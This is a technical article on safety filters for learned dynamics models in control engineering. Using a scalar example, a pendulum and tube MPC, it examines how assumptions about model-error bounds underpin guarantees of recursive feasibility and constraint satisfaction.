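# The model-error assumptions behind the guarantees of learned-model safety filters

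## Safety filters, predictive control and what a guarantee says

A safety filter is a module that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller may be a policy from reinforcement learning (a method that improves behaviour by trial and reward), a hand-tuned regulator or a human driver. At every step the controller proposes an action, and the filter passes it on if safety can still be guaranteed afterwards. Otherwise the filter replaces it with an action that preserves the guarantee. Engineers like this arrangement because only the filter needs a safety proof, so the controller can pursue any objective.

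The proof needs a model that predicts how the machine responds to actions. No model is exact, and one fitted to data can be badly wrong in situations the data doesn't cover. Every guarantee for a filter that uses such a model therefore depends on assumptions about how wrong the model can be.

### The model, its error and the constraints

A dynamics model is a function $f$ that takes the present state $x$ (the numbers that describe the machine at one instant, such as position and speed) and an action $u$, and returns a prediction of the next state. The true next state $x^+$ differs from the prediction by the model error $w$:

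$$x^+ = f(x,u) + w.$$

The disturbance $w$ includes the effects of wind gusts, worn parts and the approximation of continuous motion by discrete steps. The designer assumes that $w$ always lies in some set $W$, called the disturbance set. For safety, the state must stay in a set $X$ (the car on the road, the temperature below its limit). Physical limits keep the action in a set $U$ (the motor has a maximum torque).

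A single-number system is enough to show nearly everything that follows:

$$x^+ = 1.2x + u + w, \qquad |x|\le 1,\quad |u|\le 0.3,\quad |w|\le \bar w.$$

Here $x$ is the deviation from a set point, and $\bar w$ is the assumed error bound. Without any action, the deviation grows by 20% per step, and the action can correct it by at most 0.3.

A filter must check more than whether the next state lies in $X$, because the system may be unable to stay in $X$ from there. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may have reached a state from which no steering can keep it there. The filter therefore needs an invariant set, a set of states in which some choice of allowed actions can keep the system forever. The set is robustly invariant if allowed actions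 can keep the system in it despite any error in $W$.

### The filter as an optimisation problem

Ideally, a filter would minimise the total change to the controller's actions over the whole future, subject to the constraints. Wabersich and colleagues compute this ideal for a simulated pendulum whose controller alternates between full torque in each direction. The ideal filter overrides the controller for about the first two seconds and not after that. This requires all the controller's later proposals in advance, which are not available to a real filter, so practical filters minimise only the change to the present action.

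Predictive control, usually abbreviated MPC for model predictive control, supplies the machinery. An MPC controller uses the model to plan a finite sequence of actions, applies the first, measures the new state and plans again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this into a filter for nonlinear systems with learned models. In its simplest form, with a model taken to be exact, the filter receives a proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$ at time $k$ and solves

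$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ & \|u_{\text{prop}} - u_0\| \\
\text{subject to}\ & x_0 = x(k), \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \\
& x_i \in X,\ u_i \in U \quad (i=0,\dots,N-1), \\
& x_N \in T .
\end{aligned}
$$

The terminal set $T$ is a region in which a known terminal controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. If the proposal can serve as the first action of such a plan, the minimum is zero and the filter passes the proposal unchanged. The rest of the plan is a backup, so the machine must remain able to enter $T$ but does not have to do so.

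In the scalar example, a convenient terminal set is $|x|\le 0.25$ with terminal controller $u=-1.2x$, which brings the predicted state to zero in one step and stays within the input limit of 0.3. Suppose the horizon is $N=4$ steps, the state is 0.5 and the proposed action is 0.3. The proposed action would lead to 0.9, and three further steps at $u=-0.3$ would only bring the state down to 0.463, outside the terminal set. The largest first action that still allows the plan to reach the terminal set within the horizon is about 0.177, so the filter applies that instead. The predicted states are then 0.777, 0.632, 0.458 and 0.25.

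### Three families of filter

Predictive filters compute a backup plan by solving an optimisation problem within every control step. The safe set is defined implicitly as the states from which that problem has a solution. Because the filters don't need an explicit description of this set, they can handle systems with many state variables, but they must solve the problem in the time each step allows. Some related filters fix the backup manoeuvre in advance and only simulate it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and notes that they are cautious for the same reason. The filter tests whether the backup manoeuvre is safe, so it may override a controller whose own continuation would also have been safe.

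A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Among the actions that keep $h$ from falling too fast, the filter picks the one nearest to the proposed action. The condition is $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so the closer the state is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. For many systems the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program, which takes very little time. Finding a valid $h$ is the hard part, especially when the actuators are weak.

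Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, for each state, the largest worst-case margin to the constraints that any control can achieve over the whole future. The states with non-negative margin form the largest possible safe set, and the filter need not intervene until the state reaches the boundary of that set. The usual algorithms work on a grid over the state space, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wabersich and colleagues needed about a minute on a laptop for the two-variable pendulum, using a grid of 101 by 201 points.

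*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes all such filters as having a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, a monitor that checks proposed actions, and a rule for intervening. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) likewise treats the three families as three ways to obtain an invariant set. A model error therefore threatens all three, though where it enters is easiest to see in a predictive filter.

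### A guarantee written out

A safety guarantee is a conditional statement. For the predictive filter above it has four premises.

- Error premise: the true next state equals the prediction, so $w=0$ at every step.
- Terminal premise: $T$ lies inside $X$, and from every state in $T$ the terminal controller gives an allowed action after which the predicted next state is again in $T$.
- Start premise: the planning problem has a solution at time 0.
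- Execution premise: at every step the filter knows the state exactly, and the solver finds a valid plan in time whenever one exists.

The conclusion is that $x(k)\in X$ and $u(k)\in U$ at every time $k\ge 0$, whatever the controller proposes.

The method is attractive because its guarantee does not depend on the quality of the controller, but the premises do cover everything else about the real machine. Authors tend to state the execution premise only in passing, if at all. For instance, Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements of the state and do not address estimation.

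### Recursive feasibility and its proof

The proof depends on recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. Without this property, the filter could approve an action and have no safe plan one step later. The standard argument constructs the next plan by shifting the previous one by one step and extending it with the terminal controller.

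Suppose that at time $k$ the filter found a plan with actions $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ and states $x_0^*,\dots,x_N^*$, and applied $u_0^*$.

1. The machine is now at $x(k+1)=x_1^*$, exactly where the plan put it. This step uses the error premise.
2. Drop the action already taken. The remaining actions $u_1^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ lead from $x_1^*$ to $x_N^*$ through states that the old plan had already checked against the constraints.
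3. The shortened plan lacks one action. Since $x_N^*$ lies in $T$, append the terminal controller's action there. That action is allowed, the new final state lies in $T$ again, and $x_N^*$, now an intermediate state, satisfies the state constraint because $T$ lies inside $X$. All of this uses the terminal premise.
4. A valid plan of full length therefore exists at time $k+1$. By the execution premise the solver finds it or one that changes the new proposal less.

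A plan exists at time 0 by the start premise, and at every later time by induction. Each plan starts at the current state, and its first action is the one the filter applies, so this state and action satisfy their constraints.

The earlier example illustrates this argument. After one step, the old plan still contains the states 0.777, 0.632, 0.458 and 0.25, and the terminal controller adds a step from 0.25 to 0. If the model is wrong by 0.15 in that first step, the true state is 0.927 instead of 0.777. Even with full correction throughout, a four-step plan can reach the terminal set only from states up to 0.897, so the planning problem has no solution. The constraint $|x|\le 1$ still holds, but the filter has no certified input to apply. More generally, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) state in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make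 a predictive safety filter fail.

Only step 1 of the proof failed directly, but repairing it affects the other steps. The robust version of the theorem replaces $w=0$ with $w\in W$. The filter must then plan against limits stricter than the real ones, so that the true state can stray from the plan without violating the real limits, and the final set must also withstand the errors. Each change makes the filter more cautious by an amount that depends on $W$.

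The extension in step 3 is not always needed. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter, the terminal set need not be invariant, as long as the terminal controller satisfies the constraints forever once the system has entered the set. If no full-length plan exists at some step, the filter solves the problem with a horizon of $N-1$, then $N-2$, and so on, following the tail of the last good plan until the system reaches the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. The shift still needs an accurate model or a margin for its error.

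Their main theorem for uncertain models is conditional in the same way but has more premises. It assumes a safe terminal set, a tracking controller that shrinks small deviations from a plan, and an error estimate that varies smoothly with state and action. Under these assumptions, for every degree of constraint tightening there is some error size $\hat e>0$ such that the filter keeps the system safe at the chosen probability, provided that model errors stay below $\hat e$ and the first planning problem has a solution. The theorem establishes that such an $\hat e$ exists but does not give its value. They suggest finding a value by simulation, sampling starting states and models and reducing $\hat e$ until every run meets the tightened limits. In their own test, a pendulum learned to swing up within eight episodes (30 seconds in all) without a violation, and they chose the tightening through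 such sampling. This is sensible engineering, but the safety claim then depends on the simulated cases being representative, which the theorem does not establish.

### Three conclusions that sound alike

"The filter keeps the system safe" can mean at least three different things.

Under a robust guarantee, the state stays in $X$ at all times for every sequence of errors in $W$, even one chosen by an adversary. The guarantee involves no probability. If one error falls outside $W$, the theorem guarantees nothing from then on.

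A stage-wise guarantee bounds the risk at each time separately:

$$\Pr\big(x(k)\in X\big)\ge p \quad\text{for each } k.$$

A joint guarantee bounds the risk of the whole run:

$$\Pr\big(x(k)\in X \text{ for all } k\big)\ge p.$$

Whether "for all" is outside or inside the probability makes a large difference. With $p=0.99$ and a run of 100 steps, the stage-wise guarantee holds in all three of the following cases. If the same 1% of runs violate the constraint at every step, the chance of a run without any violation is 99%. If violations are independent from step to step, it is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If a different 1% of runs violate the constraint at each step, with no overlap, every run violates it exactly once and the chance is zero.

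Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, work out what a designer must pay to go from the stage-wise form to the joint one. If each of $N$ steps is safe with probability at least $s$, adding up the risks shows that the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-N+Ns$. To secure a joint probability $S$ this way, one needs

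$$s \ge 1-\frac{1-S}{N}.$$

To guarantee 95% over 100 steps, the union bound requires 99.95% per step, and over 1,000 steps it requires 99.995%. These per-step figures can be higher than necessary because the bound doesn't account for the fact that violations at neighbouring steps often occur together. But without some knowledge of that dependence, no lower figure is sufficient.

Probabilistic guarantees also complicate recursive feasibility. Wang and Gros observe that a policy can meet its joint safety target at the start and still, after an unlucky sequence of disturbances, reach a state from which the remaining probability of safety is below the target. The guarantee holds only as an average over runs. Unbounded errors make the problem worse. A robustly invariant terminal set ensures recursive feasibility when disturbances are bounded, but according to *Stochastic Model Predictive Control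 with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018), it does not in general do so when they are unbounded.

Many learned-model filters reach a joint guarantee by a shorter route, and it is easy to misread. The designer builds a set that contains the model error at every state and action, all at once, with probability at least $p$, and then designs a robust filter for that set. Wabersich and colleagues give the calculation:

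$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ \ge\ \Pr(\text{safe}\mid \text{bound holds})\cdot \Pr(\text{bound holds}) \ \ge\ 1\cdot p .$$

The probability in the guarantee applies only to its premise, the error bound. If the system is fixed but unknown, the bound is either permanently correct or permanently incorrect, and a 95% probability describes the designer's uncertainty about which system they have. It does not mean that the filter fails on one day in twenty. Because the bound's correctness does not change over time, the guarantee can cover an unlimited future. If the errors were instead independent noise, with a fixed, nonzero chance of exceeding the bound at each step, the probability that the bound holds forever would be zero.

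### The safe set in the example

For the scalar system one can compute the largest robustly invariant interval by hand. Consider the interval from $-r$ to $r$, with $r\le 1$. At a state $x$ the best action moves the prediction $1.2x+u$ as close to zero as the limit of 0.3 permits, which leaves a distance of $\max(0,\,1.2|x|-0.3)$. The error can add up to $\bar w$. The edge $|x|=r$ is the worst case, so the interval is robustly invariant exactly when

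$$\max(0,\ 1.2r-0.3)+\bar w\ \le\ r .$$

This requires both $r\ge\bar w$, since the error alone can move the state that far from the centre, and $1.2r-0.3+\bar w\le r$, which simplifies to $r\le 1.5-5\bar w$. The largest interval therefore has half-width $1.5-5\bar w$, capped at 1 by the state constraint. It exists only if $1.5-5\bar w\ge\bar w$, which means $\bar w\le 0.25$.

| Assumed bound $\bar w$ | Half-width of the largest safe interval | Largest action a filter can allow at $x=0.5$ |
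|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | none: the state lies outside the interval |
| above 0.25 | no such interval | none |

The right-hand column follows from the same inequality. The predicted next state must stay at least $\bar w$ inside the edge, so at $x=0.5$ the action can be at most the smaller of $r-\bar w-0.6$ and 0.3. The machine is the same in every row, so the assumed bound alone determines how large the safe set is and whether the filter lets the controller push outward at full strength or forces it to correct at full strength.

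Raising the error bound $\bar w$ to as much as 0.1 does not shrink the interval, because the actuator is still strong enough to counteract the error. Beyond that, each additional 0.01 of assumed error reduces the half-width by 0.05. This factor of five is $1/(1.2-1)$. It is larger for a system that diverges more slowly without control, but so is the interval from which the error's effect is subtracted.

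A state outside the interval can take several steps to become unsafe. With $\bar w=0.15$, if the state starts at 0.8 and every step has full correction and an error of $+0.15$, the excess over 0.75 grows by 20% per step and the state passes 1 at the ninth step. A learned model with a constant bias of 0.15 would cause this, but random errors that average out probably would not.

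## The bound on one-step model error

In the scalar example, $\bar w$ determined how large the safe set was and how much the filter restricted the controller. With a learned model, the designer has to get this number from data. The claim "the error is at most 0.1" is too vague for data to support because it doesn't specify where or when the bound holds. A bound that holds near the set point today may fail near the limits or once a bearing has worn.

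### What a bound has to specify

Wabersich and Zeilinger write the true system as $f(x,u;\theta_{\text{true}})$, where $\theta_{\text{true}}$ is a list of unknown parameters. The filter predicts with an estimate $\bar\theta$, so the model error at time $k$ is

$$e(k)=f(x(k),u(k);\theta_{\text{true}})-f(x(k),u(k);\bar\theta).$$

This error covers a single step from the true state. Errors accumulate over a longer prediction, and the system may amplify them, so a bound on $e$ does not directly bound the error of a whole plan. Their system also has no noise, so the same state and action always produce the same error. The $w$ in the scalar example is broader because it also includes gusts.

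A usable bound on the error specifies four things.

- A set that contains the error. A limit on the error's length (its norm) allows equal errors in all directions, which makes little sense when one component is an angle and another a speed. A box or an ellipsoid can have a different width for each.
- The region of states and actions where the bound holds.
- The time span, which may be one step, one run or the machine's whole life.
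- The confidence level, together with what is random: the unknown parameters, the training data or the noise.

### Uniform, state-dependent and parametric bounds

A uniform bound is a single set of possible errors for the whole region. A state-dependent bound is a map $\mathcal E(x,u)$ that gives a set for each state and action. Under parameter uncertainty, the designer knows the form of the equations and a range for their parameters, which together determine the possible errors at each state.

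Suppose that in the scalar example the noise is at most 0.1 and the true slope lies anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, while the model uses 1.2. The slope then adds an error of up to $0.1|x|$. Since $|x|\le 1$, a designer who wants a uniform bound can add another 0.1 to the disturbance, for a total of 0.2, and the formula from the previous section gives a safe half-width of $1.5-5\cdot 0.2=0.5$. If the designer keeps the slope error proportional to $x$, the condition at the edge of the interval becomes

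$$1.2r-0.3+0.1r+0.1\le r,$$

which gives $r\le 0.667$. Both calculations use the same knowledge about the same machine.

| Treatment of the slope error | Safe half-width | Largest action allowed at $x=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| No slope error | 1 | 0.3 |
| Uniform, over $\lvert x\rvert\le 1$ | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Uniform, over $\lvert x\rvert\le 0.667$ | 0.667 | −0.1 |
| Proportional to $x$ | 0.667 | −0.083 |

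The third row shows that most of the loss comes from the region over which the error is bounded. Inside $|x|\le 0.667$ the total error is at most 0.167, and a uniform bound of 0.167 gives a half-width of exactly 0.667. The argument is sound as long as the state starts inside this interval, because each step then keeps the state where the bound applies. This starting condition prevents circularity, even though the bound holds only inside the interval and the interval is safe only if the bound holds.

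Treating the slope as a fixed parameter doesn't enlarge the interval further, because a slope of 1.3 at every step is already the worst case. But it lets the designer use a measurement at one state to learn about the error at all the others. If data narrow the slope to between 1.15 and 1.25, the half-width grows to 0.8.

### The filter with an uncertain model

The predictive safety filter in its nominal form has one constraint that the simplified version in the previous section left out. Every planned pair of state and action must lie in a region where the model is exact. A learned model usually has no such region, so Wabersich and Zeilinger replace this constraint with a limit on how uncertain the model may be along the plan. With planned states $\mu_i$ and planned actions $v_i$, and for sets that shrink by simple scaling, the filter solves

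$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ & \|u_{\text{prop}}-v_0\| \\
\text{subject to}\ & \mu_0=x(k),\quad \mu_{i+1}=f(\mu_i,v_i;\bar\theta),\\
& \mu_i\in(1-\epsilon_i)X,\quad v_i\in(1-\epsilon_i)U,\\
& \mathcal E(\mu_i,v_i)\subseteq(1-\epsilon_i)\bar{\mathcal E} \quad (i=0,\dots,N-1),\\
& \mu_N\in(1-\epsilon_N)T.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal E}$ is the set of errors the designer will tolerate, and $\mathcal E(\mu_i,v_i)$ is the set of errors at $(\mu_i,v_i)$ that are consistent with the data. The filter may plan through a region only if the second set is contained in the first. A uniform bound removes the map constraint.

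The advantage of the map is clearest when data are scarce. If all the data come from near a pendulum's resting position, a uniform bound would also have to cover the model's errors at the top, which would make it too large to use. With the map, the filter can use a small tolerated error near the bottom and let the pendulum go higher as new data reduce the uncertainty there.

The factors $\epsilon_i$ start at zero and grow along the plan:

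$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,(1+\sqrt\rho+\dots+\sqrt\rho^{\,i-1}).$$

The designer chooses $\epsilon$, while $\rho$ is a property of the system. The value of $\rho$ comes from an assumption called incremental stabilisability, which requires that near any planned path there is a tracking controller that brings the real state closer to the planned one. At each step, a measure of their squared distance must fall to at most $\rho$ times its previous value, with $\rho<1$.

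The bound on one-step model error makes the shrinking-horizon backup usable when the model is inexact. With an exact model, the filter could fall back on the rest of its previous plan, but after an error the machine is no longer on the planned trajectory.

1. After the first action, the true state differs from the planned one by an error in $\bar{\mathcal E}$.
2. A new plan starts at the true state and uses the tracking controller to approach the old plan. After $i$ further steps the distance between the two is at most a constant times $\sqrt\rho^{\,i}$ times the largest tolerated error.
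3. The old plan kept a margin of $\epsilon_{i+1}$ at that point, and the new plan needs only $\epsilon_i$, because the point is now one step nearer. The difference, $\epsilon\sqrt\rho^{\,i}$, is available to absorb the deviation.
4. If the tolerated error is small enough compared with $\epsilon$, the new plan satisfies every state, action and terminal constraint.

The filter never has to compute the tracking controller. It only needs one to exist, since the solver will then find some valid plan.

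The new plan also passes through slightly different states, where the model may be less certain. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore assume that the map is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the error set changes by at most a constant times the distance the state and action move. They measure the change in the set as the greatest distance from a point in one set to the nearest point in the other.

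### Why the map must hold everywhere at once

The definition of the map requires that, with probability at least $p$, the error lies in $\mathcal E(x,u)$ for all states, actions and times simultaneously. Containing the error with probability $p$ at each time separately is not enough, because a single error outside the set can leave the filter without a plan.

Parameter uncertainty makes the joint requirement easier to meet. Suppose the data give a region of parameters $C$ that contains the true ones with probability $p$. The designer can then define

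$$\mathcal E(x,u)=\{f(x,u;\theta)-f(x,u;\bar\theta):\theta\in C\}.$$

If the true parameters lie in $C$, the map is correct at every state and at all times. This requires assuming that the true system has the chosen form for some value of the parameters. Gaussian processes don't fix a form in advance, but they require a smoothness assumption. For deep learning with plenty of data, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest a uniform map but give no method for choosing its size.

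### What the theorem establishes

The paper's main theorem takes a tightening $\epsilon$ as given and concludes that some error size $\hat e>0$ is small enough for it. An engineer usually has a model whose error is already known, say about 0.1, and needs a filter that tolerates it. The theorem does not guarantee that such a filter exists.

The scalar example is simple enough that we can calculate $\hat e$. We assume that the slope is known and that the tracking controller adds $-1.2$ times the deviation to the planned action, which removes the deviation in one step. The margins are then the same from the first predicted state onwards, so $\epsilon_i=\epsilon$. Correcting an error $e$ takes $1.2|e|$ of extra action, and the plan reserves $0.3\epsilon$ for corrections, so the filter tolerates errors up to $\hat e=0.25\epsilon$. The terminal set $|x|\le 0.25$ gives the same limit.

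To tolerate an error of 0.1, the designer needs $\epsilon=0.4$. After the first step, the plan must then keep $|x|\le 0.6$ and $|u|\le 0.18$, and it must end within 0.15 of the set point. A four-step filter accepts states up to $|x|=0.638$, compared with 0.897 when the model is exact. The largest robustly invariant interval for this error has half-width 1, so the machine could also be kept safe from states with $|x|$ between 0.638 and 1, but this design does not find plans that do so.

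The result is worse with the uncertain slope and the map constraint. The error set has half-width $0.1+0.1|x|$, and from the second planned step it must fit inside a tolerance of $0.25\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$. The half-width is at least 0.1 and the tolerance never exceeds 0.0625, so no state has a valid four-step plan. The theorem is still true, but its premise that a valid plan exists at the start fails everywhere, even though the direct calculation found a safe interval of half-width 0.667. A larger terminal set with a gentler tracking controller and a shorter horizon would help. But in general, a proof that some small enough error is tolerable does not show that a real model's error is that small.

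*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), a later revision of the same paper, weakens the theorem in one respect by requiring the map's Lipschitz constant to be at most $c\,\epsilon$ for a sufficiently small constant $c$. This closes a gap in the earlier proof. Shrinking the tolerated set leaves proportionally less room for the map to vary, so the size of the error cancels out of the inequality, whereas the earlier proof assumed that a smaller tolerated error would always make changes in the map harmless. A smaller tolerated error therefore does not help when a model's uncertainty rises steeply outside the data, and the designer needs a larger $\epsilon$ or a smoother map.

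The revised proof also shows that the tolerable error grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ only up to a point, because a larger error could carry the state out of the neighbourhood in which the tracking controller works. If the uncertainty is so large that no first plan exists, the suggested remedies are a longer horizon or a lower safety probability $p$, though lowering $p$ shrinks the map without improving the model.

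### The pendulum test

The pendulum in the first version had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without leaving the range from −60° to 185°. The time step was 0.05 seconds and the horizon was 20 steps. The swing-up succeeded, but this result is only loosely related to the theorem.

Wabersich and Zeilinger chose $\rho=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ based on sampling. These values shrink the limits by 38% at the end of the horizon, so every plan has one second to bring the pendulum back to within about 19° of hanging. The filter tolerated errors in angle (in radians) and angular velocity (in radians per second) that added up to at most 0.02. Full torque changes the angular velocity by 0.8 radians per second in one step, so the tolerated velocity error is at most 2.5% of that change.

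For the map, they used a box of one posterior standard deviation, the spread left in the prediction after fitting the model, and assigned it no probability. If the posterior is Gaussian with independent components, both errors have only about a 47% chance of falling inside the box at any one state and action. The theorem could therefore guarantee a probability of no more than about 47% for this map, however well the run went.

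The learned model also could not represent the simulated pendulum exactly, because the pendulum's equations contain the sine of the angle and the model used polynomials up to the fifth power. Even the best such polynomial differs from the sine by about 0.008 somewhere in the permitted range, which causes an error of about 0.008 radians per second per step in the predicted velocity, or 40% of the tolerance. The posterior standard deviation does not include this error, because it measures only uncertainty about the coefficients, assuming the polynomial form is correct.

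The theorem's proof is general, but the designers assumed that most of its premises held for this pendulum. They report no check of the map's joint coverage or of incremental stabilisability, although the paper includes a test for the latter based on linearising the model. They used simulations to judge whether a tolerance of 0.02 was small enough. The terminal premise is better supported, because a hanging pendulum released within 30° at up to 30° per second, with no torque, stays far inside the limits. The start premise holds because the solver found a plan.

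The revised version adds a pendulum test that improves on several of these points. The model now includes a sine term, so it can represent the true equations, and the map has a stated level of 95%. However, that level applies to each state and action separately. Near the hanging position alone, three combinations of parameters affect each of the two outputs, and under a Gaussian posterior the probability that all of them lie within the map at once is at most about 79%. With ten initial data points, the filter allowed only cautious movements. After the model learned from the 18,000 samples gathered in that experiment, the controller completed the swing-up.

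In this test, with $\rho=0.999$, $\epsilon=0.02$ and a horizon of 50 steps, the tightening shrinks the terminal set from 30° to about 0.4°. Plans that end in such a small set can exist because the simulation has no noise and every term of the model is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest, so the model's uncertainty there is exactly zero. It would not be zero for a real pendulum in a draught.

A second test used a simulated quadrotor, with a target probability of 90%. With the filter, the quadrotor stayed within its limits in all 240 learning episodes. With the same learning method and no filter, it often hit the ground. This is good evidence that the method works on a larger system, but weak evidence for the 90% figure, because that figure is the probability that the error bound is right for a system drawn at random, and all 240 episodes used the same quadrotor.

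To check a design, Wabersich and Zeilinger again propose random simulations, this time to count how many finite runs stay safe. They present this as an alternative to satisfying the assumptions formally. The simulations test the filter with one controller, so the result does not extend to arbitrary controllers. The simulated systems also come from the learned distribution, so the test cannot detect an error in the model's form.

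### Earlier and related certification schemes

The same group's other schemes bound the error differently. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a linear model and assumes that one bounded set contains all of the model's error, including noise and any nonlinear behaviour. The bound is uniform over all permitted states and actions and holds with certainty. If no new plan exists, the scheme follows the stored one and explicitly corrects for deviations from it, so this scheme does require the designer to supply a tracking controller. The bound is much simpler to state, but for a strongly nonlinear machine the set may be so large that it leaves little room for planning.

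Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, split the disturbance into model error and random noise. With probability at least $p_\theta$, the model error must stay in a bounded set at all states, actions and times simultaneously. The noise is independent from step to step and may be unbounded, so the scheme can offer only a stage-wise guarantee. In the scalar example, the slope error would count as model error and the gusts as noise.

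Taken literally, the paper's assumption on the model error must hold over the whole infinite state space. Even a small error in the model's slope violates it, because an error of, say, $0.1|x|$ grows without limit. The paper notes that its method for deriving the set from data satisfies the assumption on a bounded region. Unbounded noise can eventually push the state out of any such region, so a guarantee for all time also needs an argument about what happens outside it.

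## How robust and tube predictive control use a disturbance set

The linear certification scheme of Wabersich and Zeilinger takes both its bounded error set and its tracking controller from tube MPC. A tube is a sequence of sets around the planned path that contains the true state as long as every error lies in the disturbance set. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022) write in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* that the first predictive safety filter used the version of tube MPC from *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005).

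### From the disturbance set to tightened limits

The real system is $x^+=Ax+Bu+w$, where $A$ and $B$ are known matrices and $w$ lies in $W$. The construction has four steps.

1. Split the state into a planned part $z$ and a deviation $e=x-z$. The plan follows the model without any disturbance, $z^+=Az+Bv$. The real machine receives the planned action plus a correction, $u=v+K(x-z)$, with a fixed feedback gain $K$. Subtracting the two equations gives $e^+=(A+BK)e+w$, in which the plan no longer appears.
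2. Find a set $S$ that the deviation cannot leave. For every $e$ in $S$ and every $w$ in $W$, the next deviation $(A+BK)e+w$ must again lie in $S$.
3. Subtract $S$ from the constraints. The planned state must stay in $Z$, the set of all $z$ for which $z+e$ lies in $X$ whatever the deviation $e$ in $S$. The planned action must stay in a set $V$ that leaves room for the correction $Ke$ in the same way.
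4. Plan with the remaining limits, as if there were no disturbance.

As a safety filter, the result is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{z_0,v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ & \|u_{\text{prop}}-v_0-K(x(k)-z_0)\| \\
\text{subject to}\ & x(k)-z_0\in S,\quad z_{i+1}=Az_i+Bv_i,\\
& z_i\in Z,\ v_i\in V\quad(i=0,\dots,N-1),\\
& z_N\in Z_f .
\end{aligned}
$$

The optimiser also chooses the plan's initial state $z_0$, which need not be the measured state. This free starting point is the main idea of Mayne, Seron and Raković's controller, and it makes the proof short. The designer computes $S$, $Z$ and $V$ in advance, so the optimisation problem at each step is hardly larger than with an exact model.

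### The tube in the scalar example

With $\bar w=0.1$ and $K=-0.7$, the deviation follows $e^+=0.5e+w$. An interval of half-width $s$ is invariant if $0.5s+0.1\le s$, so the smallest one has $s=0.2$. The planned state must therefore satisfy $|z|\le 0.8$. The correction can use up to $0.7\cdot 0.2=0.14$ of the input, which leaves $|v|\le 0.16$ for the plan.

At $z=0.8$, an action of $-0.16$ gives $1.2\cdot 0.8-0.16=0.8$, which keeps the planned state where it is. The whole interval $|z|\le 0.8$ can therefore serve as the terminal set, with terminal controller $v=-0.2z$. The real state may be up to 0.2 further out than the planned one, so the filter accepts every state from −1 to 1, the largest robustly invariant interval for this error. The design in the previous section accepted only states up to 0.638 for the same error because its plans had to end within 0.15 of the set point, rather than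 within 0.8.

Other gains give the same set of accepted states but not the same filter.

| Feedback gain | Tube half-width | State limit for the plan | Input limit for the plan | States accepted | Largest action allowed at $x=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | $\lvert x\rvert\le 1$ | 0.033 |
| −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | $\lvert x\rvert\le 1$ | 0.183 |
| −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | $\lvert x\rvert\le 1$ | 0.3 |

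With the gain of −0.7, the plan that allows the largest action starts at 0.533 and moves to 0.8. The deviation after that step is at most 0.117, but the plan uses a margin of 0.2, so the filter rejects some safe actions. The gain of −1.2 avoids this because it removes each deviation in one step. In systems with several state variables, such a strong correction often needs more input than the actuators have available, and then the choice of gain also changes which states the filter accepts.

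### What the proof assumes

Suppose the filter found a plan at time $k$ with states $z_0^*,\dots,z_N^*$. The real state lies within $S$ of $z_0^*$, and after one step it lies within $S$ of $z_1^*$ for any error in $W$. The filter can therefore start its next plan at $z_1^*$, reuse the rest of the old plan and add one step with the terminal controller. The proof is the same as for an exact model, except that the real state only has to be within $S$ of the planned state instead of equal to it.

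*A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control* (Raković and Mayne, 2005) states the assumptions behind this argument for a closely related controller.

The dynamics must be linear and known, because otherwise the subtraction in the first step leaves terms that depend on the plan. The designer can count an error in a learned $A$ as part of $w$, like the slope error in the previous section, but only over a bounded region. In Raković and Mayne's numerical example, the two state variables must stay below 1.85 and 2 but have no lower limits, and the run starts with the second at −8.5. A disturbance set of fixed size could not cover an error proportional to the state over that unbounded region.

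The disturbance set must be compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary. Raković and Mayne also assume that it is convex and contains zero. They assume nothing about the probabilities of disturbances, which suits learned models because their errors are usually systematic. Without probabilities, the filter must always allow for the worst sequence of disturbances in the set.

The feedback must stabilise the deviation, and the resulting set $S$ must leave some room inside the limits. Even a stabilising gain can leave no room if the errors are large or the actuators weak. Raković and Mayne allow a piecewise linear feedback in place of the single gain $K$, chosen by optimisation to keep the tube and the corrections small. In their example, the errors are at most 0.5 in each variable. One can calculate from the feedback they publish that the tube takes up half of each state limit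 and that the corrections reserve 0.88 of the available input of 2.4.

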